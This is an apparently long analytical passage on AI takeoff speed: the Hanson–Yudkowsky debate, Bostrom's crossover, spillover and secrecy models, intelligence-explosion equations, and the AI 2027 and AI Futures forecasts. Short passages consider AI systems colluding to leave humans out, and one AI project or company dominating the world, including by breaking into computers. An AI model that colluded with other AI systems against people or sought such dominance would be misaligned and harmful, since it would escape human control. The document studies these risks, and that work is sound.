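Hanson thinks most software innovation follows cheaper hardware, because good ideas often exist already but go unused until computers are cheap enough to run them. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter much more. He guessed in 2008 that an ordinary desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as smart as a human, and that one from 1996 might be enough.

AI developers have since needed far more computing power than that. Neural networks were an old idea by 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet started the deep learning boom. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, AlexNet's most important feature was that it ran on graphics processors, which let its creators train a much larger network. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in machine-learning runs doubled about every six months, growing about 65,000-fold. Anyone who had believed Yudkowsky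 would have found this extremely surprising.

Yudkowsky has since suggested that researchers use so much computing power because they aren't clever enough to manage with less. If so, a more capable AI might find methods that need much less. His view would then still hold, but nobody can test this suggestion properly before such an AI exists.

Bostrom treats the history of neural networks as a possible overhang, but that history fits Hanson's argument just as well, because anyone could buy graphics processors and many groups advanced together.

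A project that needs enormous amounts of computing power also needs chip factories, electricity and funding, so a small group working alone couldn't run it. But Hanson's review considers a tiny project, and his argument is weaker against a laboratory that already has a large share of the world's AI chips. Such a laboratory needs a much smaller advantage to pull ahead than a project that starts with a millionth of the world's resources.

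### Would AI systems share what they learn?

Even a very powerful method wouldn't put one project far ahead if every other project could use it too. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought AI systems would have trouble sharing what they learned. Programs had very different designs, and nobody could buy knowledge from one and add it to another. Even two copies of the same program might form different concepts when they saw their first apple, and would then be thinking in different languages. He thought improvements to a system's own code would be just as hard to share, so he expected the gains to stay with the system that made them.

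Hanson replied that new technologies usually appear in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a few. Some early cars, for example, ran on steam. Commercial developers have good reason to follow common standards, which let them build on each other's work, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat them. He also listed conditions that keep a winner from getting too far ahead, including leaks of information, shared standards and a need for supplies from other firms. He thinks leaks are the main reason farming and industry produced less lopsided results than some earlier innovations, such as the form of life that eliminated all others on Earth.

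*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* calls Hanson the clear winner on this point. AI developers have largely settled on neural networks, and to a great extent on one design, the transformer, so a better transformer can help with speech, images and text. They routinely adapt a network trained on one task to do another. If two image generators have the same design and started from the same training, developers can average the numbers inside them and get a sensible mixture of the two.

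Although the technical barriers turned out to be low, the leading project could try to keep its progress secret instead of sharing it. Yudkowsky suggested that even a two-year takeoff might stay local. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping the secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

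Hanson's main argument against secrecy is that it costs money. A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, which pays for the next one. A project that isolates itself stops others from building on its work but loses this income. AI laboratories have avoided part of this loss by selling the use of a model while keeping the model itself and their training methods private. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that any company that sells software without the source code does something similar, though such secrets normally add only a little to the progress that a company gets from outside. A laboratory can therefore earn money without giving away its methods, but it does give its customers better tools, and some of them may be rivals. How soon those rivals also learn the methods has to be measured.

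*Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* illustrates the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson with a hypothetical company that finds a potion that makes its employees work ten times as fast. The company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a rival bought it. According to the essay, Yudkowsky and Hanson differ essentially over whether the potion would spread in these ways. This fairly describes their disagreement about sharing, but Hanson also doubts that any one potion could make people so much better at everything.

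### One project or the whole AI industry

In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky also considered a world in which many AI systems trade improvements and none gets far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky doesn't think this sharing would solve the problem for humans, because the AI systems could use the improvements directly while human brains would keep working as they always had. He compares humans in this world to a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt new technology. Hanson accepts that the AI sector as a whole might grow very quickly, but he expects property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace, because the AI systems would need them to deal with each other. Yudkowsky replies that the AI systems could easily agree among themselves to leave humans out.

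In later writing, Hanson still expects fast growth across the whole economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a post in which he says that, if past trends continue, the world economy is likely to go through a roughly decade-long transition sometime in the next few centuries. Afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. He expects steady growth outside such transitions because individual innovations are usually tiny next to the world economy. In another post, quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he compares worries about AI with worries about too much immigration, or about giving young people too much freedom to change traditions. These worries are about how a whole society changes and don't depend on one machine taking over.

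Much of the current case for a rapid takeoff doesn't depend on that either. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) writes that many people in AI safety expect AI systems to do most of the work of building better AI within a few years. They expect this feedback loop to speed up progress dramatically and soon produce systems far more capable than any human. This could happen across the industry, with chips, data and methods moving between companies and no laboratory ever getting very far ahead.

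## How the crossover moves when the rest of the world improves

If chips, data and methods move between companies, an AI project has to catch up with a world that is also improving. In the 2014 discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one participant pointed out that this improvement would move the crossover in Bostrom's diagram but not the mark for strong superintelligence, which is tied to 2014. If better technology or institutions made people more productive, outsiders would contribute more to the system, and the system would have to contribute more itself to outweigh them. It could therefore become strongly superintelligent before it reached the crossover, although Bostrom's diagram puts the crossover first.

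Another participant wanted to redraw the diagram with every line rising, because people come to take their tools for granted. A team with good AI tools might one day do things that would count as strong superintelligence now, and nobody would call it that. People may well talk this way, but fixed lines are still useful for judging what a system can do.

### Catching up with a growing world

A made-up example shows how much the world's own improvement could matter. Suppose a project starts with a millionth of civilization's capability and doubles twice a year. A million is about 20 doublings, so the project catches up in 10 years if the world stands still. If the world doubles every 15 years, as the economy does now, the project needs 10.3 years.

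Now suppose that some of the project's improvement also spills over to everyone else. Let *s* be the share of the project's growth rate that the world gains on top of its ordinary growth. The number of years until the project catches up is then

$$T = \frac{\log_2 10^6}{2\,(1-s) - \tfrac{1}{15}}$$

| Rest of the world | Its doubling time | Years until the project catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | none | 10 |
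| Grows at its ordinary pace | 15 years | 10.3 |
| Also gains half of the project's growth rate | 11 months | 21 |
| Also gains nine-tenths of it | 6.4 months | 150 |
| Also gains about 97 percent of it or more | 6 months or less | never |

Spillover delays the crossover far more than ordinary growth in the rest of the world, which delays it by only four months. In all five cases the project passes the world's original level after ten years, so comparing it with that fixed level can't distinguish the cases. But when half the project's growth rate spills over, its capability must then grow by another factor of seven million before it catches up with the rest of the world, which has also been improving.

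A spillover of one half is large. It means that each doubling of the project's capability makes everyone else about 1.4 times as capable. That is easier to imagine for rival AI laboratories, which can adopt a better training method, than for farms and hospitals.

The share that spills over may also change with the size of the lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a leading country and a follower, assumes that the follower copies more when it is further behind:

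$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = \text{own research} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

Here *F* is the leader's capability and *F*<sub>B</sub> is the follower's. In the illustrative calibration δ is about 0.106, so copying closes almost 11 percent of the gap each month. A follower that starts six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from copying. Gan derives that figure from assumptions about the lag and the catch-up time, not from measurement. The follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely.

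The same term limits how far a leader can pull ahead. If the leader advanced at a steady speed *v* and the follower's own research gave it a steady speed *u*, the gap would stop growing once it reached (*v* − *u*)/δ. The leader would stay ahead, but it could widen the gap further only by accelerating or stopping the copying.

There is some evidence that developers who are behind improve faster. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares the gap between each of 12 language model developers and its best rival with the developer's improvement in later releases. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Copying would produce this pattern, but so would developers independently working on their own weak subjects. The paper finds that the pattern mainly reflects such weaknesses rather than unusually strong rivals, so it is only weak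 evidence of spillover.

Even without copying, other AI projects grow faster than the ordinary economy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which is two doublings a year, the same as the project in the example. But the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, the project would need 48 years instead of 10 to close a millionfold gap. OpenAI started with far more than a millionth of the world's stock, but its share also grew much more slowly than its computing power.

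### When outside effort grows

To reach the crossover, a system must outweigh only the part of the world's effort that goes into improving it, which is different from catching up with the world in capability. A commenter in the reading group argued that even the fastest growth doesn't guarantee a crossover, because a huge project might still trade with everyone else and benefit mainly from their innovations. For any one AI project, the outside world includes other AI projects, which may be growing just as quickly. If AI made every kind of work more productive, the rest of the economy would speed up too.

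A second made-up example puts numbers on this. Let *I* be the system's effort and *C* the effort that outsiders put into it, and let recalcitrance *R* stay constant:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{C+I}{R}, \qquad C = C_0\,e^{gt}$$

Outside effort grows at the rate *g*, and the system starts so far below *C* that its initial level hardly matters. The solution is then

$$I(t) = C_0\,\frac{e^{t/R}-e^{gt}}{1-gR}$$

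The crossover comes when *I* equals *C*, which happens at

$$t = R\,\frac{\ln(2-gR)}{1-gR}$$

At *gR* = 1 this formula gives zero divided by zero, but it approaches *R* as *gR* approaches 1.

| *gR* | Time of the crossover | Effort needed at the crossover, as a multiple of initial outside effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69*R* | 1 |
| 1 | *R* | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.39*R* | 8 |
| 1.9 | 2.56*R* | 129 |
| 2 or more | never | none |

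The product *gR* measures how fast outside effort grows relative to how fast the system would grow if it worked alone. When *gR* is 1, the two double equally quickly, and when it is 2, outside effort doubles twice as quickly. Ordinary economic growth again makes almost no difference. If *R* is one year, a world economy that doubles every 15 years moves the crossover from 8.3 months to 8.4.

When *gR* is 2 or more, the system never supplies most of its own improvement, but it ends up growing as fast as the outside effort. Its size settles at a fixed fraction of that effort's size, which is one half when *gR* is 3. The system would eventually pass any fixed level of capability, including strong superintelligence, without a crossover. This is the possibility the reading-group participant raised.

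Growing outside effort therefore delays the crossover but speeds up the system, so a late crossover doesn't mean a slow takeoff. At *gR* = 1.5, the system reaches the crossover twice as late as it would with constant outside effort, but by then it is at 8 times the initial outside level. With constant outside effort, it would have reached only 3 times that level by the same date.

All of this assumes that recalcitrance is constant. If it fell as 1/*I*, as in Bostrom's other case, the system's growth would outrun any exponential within a finite time, so there would always be a crossover.

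Applying the table to real AI development requires knowing how fast outside effort is growing. One rough indicator comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of its chips had grown 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity doubles every five and a half months. If the outside effort going into one system grew at that rate, and recalcitrance stayed constant, the system would reach the crossover only if it could double in less than 11 months by working alone. But most of those agents do other work, and the share that helps any given system could rise or fall.

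### A project that supplies itself

The faster search engine in Grace's Google example speeds up Google's own work very slightly, but it also speeds up work elsewhere, because Google gives it to everyone. If employees at other companies search about as much as Google's do, they save just as much time, and Google gets no further ahead. Even the imaginary Google that organizes people's thoughts and drives their cars would have to keep some of these services to itself to gain on companies that use them.

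Grace also compared two projects that each start at a tenth of the world's size and initially grow at the same pace. One supplies all its own inputs, so it is past the crossover from the beginning. The other gets most of its inputs from the world and reaches the crossover only when it is as large as the world. The self-supplying project takes off much sooner and more abruptly.

This may seem odd, since help ought to be useful. Bostrom's equation for falling recalcitrance reproduces the pattern:

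$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I\,(W+I)$$

Suppose two projects both start at size 0.1 and initially grow 10 percent a year, with *k* chosen separately for each to give that rate. The world's contribution *W* is 1 for the project that gets help and 0 for the self-supplying one. The self-supplying project passes the world's size after 9 years and becomes infinite in the model after 10. The project with help passes the world's size after 18.8 years and becomes infinite after 26.4.

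The difference comes from the equal starting pace. When the self-supplying project doubles in size, the effort going into it doubles. When the project with outside help doubles, its total effort rises only from 1.1 to 1.2, or about 9 percent, because most of that effort comes from outside and doesn't change. To start at the same pace with so little effort, the self-supplying project must get 11 times as much improvement from each unit of effort. If both were equally efficient, the project with outside help would start out growing 11 times as fast.

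Grace's comparison therefore shows that two projects with the same growth rate today can have very different futures, depending on where their inputs come from. It doesn't show that a project would gain by cutting itself off. The comparison also assumes that the world stays the same size. If the world grew too, the project with outside help would get more help, but the level it had to reach for the crossover would keep rising.

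### Improving itself or earning money

Unlike Grace's two projects, a real project can choose how much of its input to make and how much to buy. Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, starts from the common argument that an AI that improves itself will gain a growing advantage and end up dominating everyone else. He points out that this holds only if self-improvement is the AI's fastest way to improve. If it could improve faster by working for other people and buying what it needs, its progress would stay tied to the wider economy.

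His model has two inputs. The AI must design its own software *S*, but it can buy hardware *H* with the money it earns. It spends a share *A* of its effort on software and the rest on earning money:

$$I = \ln(SH), \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = bIA, \qquad \frac{dH}{dt} = cI\,(1-A)$$

The constants *b* and *c* give the amount of software or hardware that a unit of effort produces. The logarithm means that each doubling of either input adds the same amount of intelligence, so growth in this version eventually slows down. Hoffman then lets intelligence be any increasing function of *S*<sup>α</sup>*H*<sup>β</sup>, where α and β measure how much each input matters. The split that raises intelligence fastest is

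$$A = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

To see why, consider one more unit of effort. It raises the logarithm of *S*<sup>α</sup>*H*<sup>β</sup> by α*b*/*S* if the AI works on software and by β*c*/*H* if it earns money for hardware. The AI should move effort to the use with the larger gain until the two gains are equal. They stay equal only if software and hardware grow by the same percentage, and this rule gives the split that makes them do so. If the inputs matter equally, the AI spends half its effort on each. A higher but constant hardware price doesn't change the split, because the AI ends up with less hardware for its software.

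Hoffman also lets the outside world improve. Over time, a richer economy might pay more for the AI's work, or hardware might get cheaper. He concludes that the split stays the same, but his derivation leaves out a term. When a unit of work buys more hardware each year, the AI has to build up its hardware faster than its software to keep the two in balance, so more of its effort should go into earning money. The correct rule for staying in balance is

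$$A = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta\,(1+g/s)}$$

where *g* is now the rate at which the AI's work buys more hardware, and *s* is the growth rate of its software. If α equals β and the two rates are also equal, only a third of the effort should go into software. Hoffman's rule is nearly right when the software improves much faster than the terms of trade. Otherwise, a world that keeps improving gives the AI a reason to trade more.

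Investors can shift the AI's own split in the other direction, toward software, because their money can buy hardware but is assumed not to buy better algorithms. If the two inputs matter equally and prices are constant, the AI should put all its own work into software once investors supply more than half of the combined effort and money.

Real AI companies also divide their resources between improving models and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share the year before. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running them for customers, or roughly 60 to 40. These figures look close to Hoffman's half-and-half, but they don't confirm it, because human researchers were still directing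 the work and both companies were also spending investors' money. Anthropic, for example, had total expenses of about $9.7 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion.

Studies of language models show more clearly how much progress has come from inputs that money can buy. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For the best models, training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The compute used to train them grew about 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Private methods mattered more for smaller models, where some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others.

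The leading projects of those years therefore depended heavily on chips from outside suppliers. This doesn't mean that α is small, since companies may have bought so much hardware because investors were willing to pay for it. Whether such a project has reached the crossover depends partly on whether the chips it buys count as its own input. An AI that pays for its chips with its own earnings has arguably supplied that input itself, in Grace's sense that a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs. Under Bostrom's inequality, the chip designers' work still counts as the world's.

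### Why secrecy matters

In Hoffman's model, anyone can buy hardware, so a project can build a lasting advantage only in its algorithms. If projects share their algorithms or license them for a fee, anyone can assemble a leading AI whenever it is profitable, and a single winner is unlikely. If they keep their algorithms secret, the leader may get well ahead, and a project that puts most of its effort into private improvements starts to resemble Bostrom's self-improving system.

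Hoffman later added, in *Lessons learned from modeling AI takeoffs, and a call for collaboration*, that better cybersecurity would probably make one AI less likely to dominate by accident. One possible reason is that an AI that can't break into other people's computers has to pay for its hardware. But better security also makes it harder for rivals to steal the leader's algorithms, which would help the leader stay ahead. Better security could therefore make such dominance more or less likely, depending on whether AI systems or rival developers would do more of the stealing.

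*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the same question to whole economies. If every economy grows at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the biggest one pulls away. But smaller economies can trade and grow as one bloc, so a country with a quarter of world output would fall behind the other three-quarters. The leader needs more than half, much as a system at the crossover needs to contribute more than everyone else combined. It must also stop others from copying its technology. Forethought is most uncertain about this condition, because AI companies would make a lot of money by selling their systems to factories abroad.

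The essay also considers a single company, which would first need a monopoly on the best AI and then more physical capital than the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up, it would have to double its factories and machines every month to reach $512 trillion. The essay calls this unlikely but plausible, and notes that a company could stop its technology from leaking more easily than a country could. It estimates one doubling a year for the period just after AI can do all human work. At that pace the company would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world built nothing. A later addition to the essay says success is more plausible than this because the company might start building only after a burst of software progress had made its AI far more capable.

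## Models of acceleration inside one laboratory

Researchers call such a burst of software progress a software intelligence explosion if better software alone keeps it accelerating, with a fixed stock of chips. Most models of this process assume that AI systems already do all of a laboratory's research. Researchers use them to study whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

### The research equation

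The usual starting point is an equation that economists use to study innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

*A* is the quality of the AI software. Modellers usually measure it as efficiency, so doubling *A* lets the same chips do twice as much work. *L* is research effort, for example the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that depends on the units.

The exponent λ describes how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

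The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{\delta\,L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time the software's quality doubles.

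Now suppose that AI systems replace the human researchers. The number that a laboratory can run depends on its computing power *C* and on how efficiently the software uses it, so *L* equals *CA* in suitable units. The growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Better software now adds researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by *A*<sup>λ</sup>, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by *A*<sup>β</sup>. With fixed computing power, progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are above 1.

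Both of Bostrom's cases fit this equation with λ at 1. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to β = 1, so *r* is 1 and growth is exponential. Recalcitrance that falls as 1/*I* corresponds to β = 0, where *r* is infinite. His vertical line therefore comes from the most favourable end of the range, where the percentage gains from constant effort never shrink.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the same condition and point out a weak step in the substitution. If the software needs less compute to run, the laboratory can run more AI researchers. But if it needs less compute to train, the laboratory gets more capable researchers rather than more of them. The derivation then has to assume that the gain in capability is as useful as a proportional increase in their number.

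### What different values of r imply

Take λ = 1 and suppose that the software's first doubling takes six months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ−β</sup>, so the next one takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long. At *r* = 1.5, β is two-thirds and that ratio is 0.79. The doublings take 6 months, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to

$$\frac{6}{1-0.79} \approx 29 \text{ months}$$

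| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Months for ten doublings | Months until the curve goes vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 26 | 29 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 | 55 |
| 1 | 1 | 60 | never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 148 | never |

Physical limits would stop any real curve before it went vertical, as in Bostrom's example. The important unknown is how many doublings a laboratory gets before *r* drops below 1. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take two to three years in the top two rows and more than twelve years in the bottom one.

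The four curves also look alike at first. The second doubling is complete after 10.8 months at *r* = 1.5 and after 13.1 months at *r* = 0.8, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. A laboratory that had just automated its research might need well over a year to tell from its own progress which curve it was on.

A low *r* rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but progress can still be fast if the laboratory keeps buying chips. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and computing power doubles every year. In the equation, software growth then settles at four times the rate of computing power, so software doubles every three months. That is twice the starting pace, but growth does not keep accelerating. Whether a model holds computing power fixed can therefore matter as much as its value of *r*.

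### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* from historical data. If a field's research effort doubles once a year and its software efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year, *r* is about 1.5.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares rates of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in research effort, measured by the number of human researchers. Eth and Davidson conclude that software probably improves faster than effort grows, so *r* is probably above 1. Laboratories could then get from the first fully automated research to dramatically better AI within months on the same chips. The two main obstacles they consider are a shortage of computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new system. They expect both to slow progress but find plausible ways around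 them.

Davidson and Houlden followed this in 2025 with a model of how fast such an explosion would go, again holding computing power fixed. They mainly track how much less computing power AI systems need for the same performance, then adjust the estimates upwards because better software also makes new kinds of performance possible. They express every gain as an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel, which keeps the model simple but is an awkward way to measure a system that has better ideas.

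Ho and Whitfill's 2025 article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives more formal estimates. Chan and colleagues report that its central estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress would accelerate under the central estimates. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the previous one. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency. Progress would then reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months. By the same formula, the rate of progress would become infinite two months later.

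The λ value of 1.40 is somewhat doubtful. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers usually get in each other's way as a field grows. The ratio *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, each doubling would take 82 percent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would come after 23 months instead of 17.

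On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, which assumes that replacing human researchers with AI has no immediate effect. Elsewhere in their paper, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could support a workforce of 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. The hardware can generate about ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day, and the estimate divides this by the roughly half a million tokens that AI models used on up to eight hours of work in one set of research tasks. The paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction. How much such a workforce would raise the pace at the start depends on how many experiments it could run on the same chips.

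The data have several other problems, and they don't all push in the same direction:

- Computing power grew rapidly in the years that the estimates cover. Some software improvements work well only on very large training runs, so part of the measured software progress may really have come from more chips. This would make the estimates of *r* too high.
- Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better use of tools. Counting them would raise *r*.
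- Adding AI researchers may understate the value of better ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, improvements in capability are worth more than the equation allows.
- Ho and Whitfill measure effort by counting the different authors who published in a field. If neighbouring fields contribute ideas and grow at a different rate, *r* could come out too high or too low.

Economists have also tested the equation mainly on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, so it may not hold for a workforce that multiplies within months. The evidence makes an *r* above 1 somewhat more likely than not, but it's too weak to support any particular date for when the growth curve would go vertical.

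### The takeoff forecast in AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of a fast takeoff. They used a different method, writing a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and superintelligence soon follows. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were later. A separate supplement forecast how long the takeoff would last.

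The supplement divides the takeoff into milestones. It begins with a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Next comes a superhuman AI researcher, and the sequence ends with superintelligence. For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimated two things:

- how long human researchers would need to cross the gap by themselves, and
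- the speed-up factor at each end of the gap, meaning the rate of progress with AI help divided by the rate without it.

A simulation then raises the speed-up factor gradually as the research advances. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a gap would take humans five years to cross and that the factor rises from 5 to 25 during the crossing. The work would take a year at a constant factor of 5 and under two and a half months at a constant 25. If the factor rises by a steady percentage with each step of progress, the work takes about six months.

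The forecasters assumed no growth in computing power during the takeoff and used a version of *r* that they estimated roughly from their own guess of how long humans would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up factor took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. This is close to the 0.76 that Chan and colleagues later calculated, but it isn't independent support, because the earlier figure came from judgement and the later one has very wide error bars.

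### Newman's objection to the speed-up factors

AI 2027 forecast that a superhuman coder would make AI research five times as fast, and that superintelligence would make it 2,500 times as fast. Steve Newman thinks both numbers need much more support. In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, he points out that a factor of 2,500 means roughly a decade of progress every day and a half. That progress is measured against the pace people would manage by then without AI, which could be slower than today's because the easy improvements would be gone.

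Newman tries to reach the number by multiplying separate improvements. AI systems might choose experiments ten times as well as people do, learn five times as much from each one, avoid the bugs that ruin half of all experiments, and use a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Together these would give a factor of 2,500, though Newman thinks any one of them would be a remarkable achievement.

His objection to the factor of 5 is probably stronger, because that speed-up has to come before the really powerful systems exist. Engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code. Even if AI did 80 percent of their work instantly, the remaining 20 percent would limit them to a fivefold speed-up. Progress in AI also depends on data and on computing power for experiments, so the whole field would speed up by less than its engineers.

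He also doubts that a laboratory could learn everything it needs without experience of the outside world. When the self-driving car company Waymo rented a parking lot in San Francisco, its idle cars honked at each other at night. Nobody had foreseen this, and the problem appeared only because the cars were in a real city. In AI 2027, however, systems become superhuman at biology and business within months, which leaves little time to learn from biologists or to run a business.

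Several of the scenario's writers have answered parts of this. Eli Lifland argues that an AI can't handle large coding projects without learning some general judgement, such as how to approach a problem and when to give up on an idea. He expects this judgement to carry over to other jobs. Newman replies that such judgement might be hard to learn from coding alone, or might not carry over.

Newman also invoked Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. Daniel Kokotajlo responded that this is just the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. The AI 2027 model allows for unexpected delays, though Newman isn't sure the allowances are large enough.

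Another reply is that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. The wiki page *ai 2027* quotes this argument from the blog of co-author Scott Alexander. About half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, so if that half went ten times as fast while computing power stayed fixed, overall progress would still be five times as fast. Fixed hardware therefore doesn't cap the speed-up at a low number, but the argument assumes that AI could make algorithmic progress ten times as fast, which Newman doubts.

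Early measurements supported Newman's view. A later exchange in Second Thoughts cites the AI 2027 team's own estimate that the speedup from AI was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted for that date. A member of the team replied that the leading AI companies' revenue had meanwhile risen above the scenario's prediction. Revenue shows that customers find the systems useful, but it's only indirect evidence about the speed of research.

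### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It covers both the years before takeoff and the takeoff itself, and much of it deals with the weaknesses Newman had pointed out.

It begins with progress toward an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a project's whole coding staff. The original version extrapolated the time horizons that METR, an evaluation organization, measures on software tasks. A time horizon is normally the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with 50 percent success, but the forecasters used a stricter threshold of 80 percent. They then adjusted the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, for help from AI, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

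After that, the model focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. When AI matches the best human researcher at this, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher and people are no longer needed for the research. In the last stage, the AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, which the group defines as being twice as far above the best humans as those humans are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

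Coding matters less and less along the way, because extra programmers are little use to a project whose experiments are all waiting for chips. Research taste still helps, since better choices get more out of each experiment. The fastest takeoffs in the model therefore usually involve what the group calls a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of the speed-up quicker than the one before. Three parameters determine whether this happens:

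- how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than median ones do,
- how quickly AI systems' taste improves as their training and software improve, and
- how quickly ideas get harder to find.

In the median case there is no taste-only singularity, and each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. But progress speeds up in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent the speedup is at least as sharp as in the AI 2027 forecast. Most of the difference from AI 2027 comes from the rate at which taste improves. The group estimated this rate from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other skills, which may be a poor guide to research.

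Unlike the earlier takeoff forecast, the AI Futures Model lets computing power grow, so a project can still reach superintelligence even if the feedback loop fades. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26 percent chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43 percent chance within three. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and in the rest of the economy.

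The new model also moved the expected date of a superhuman coder. With median parameters and a time horizon that grows faster than exponentially, the AI 2027 model had given January 2027. The new one gave December 2031, and the five-year difference came from four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the project's computing power and staff | 1 year |
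| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |

The largest delay came from correcting the older model's mistaken assumption that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep growing twice as fast forever. This assumption sets β to zero in the research equation, meaning that ideas never get harder to find. The group had also made a programming error. They had also been too optimistic about how much partly capable systems would help, so Newman had been right to worry about how the process gets started.

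The shape of the time-horizon trend made just as large a difference. With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, switching from faster-than-exponential to exponential growth delayed the Automated Coder by five years, from 2029 to 2034.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses only eight parameters, so it is less open than a 33-parameter model to the suspicion that it could produce almost any result. It extends current trends in computing power and algorithms, and its median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research is late 2032. In most of its simulations, AI efficiency rises by a factor of between a thousand and ten million by 2035, and research output by a factor of 300 to 3,000, without full automation of coding or superhuman research taste. Very large gains therefore don't depend on the details of the 33-parameter model,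 although the fastest takeoffs do.

### The revisions of 2026

The forecasts then shifted earlier again, towards 2027. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

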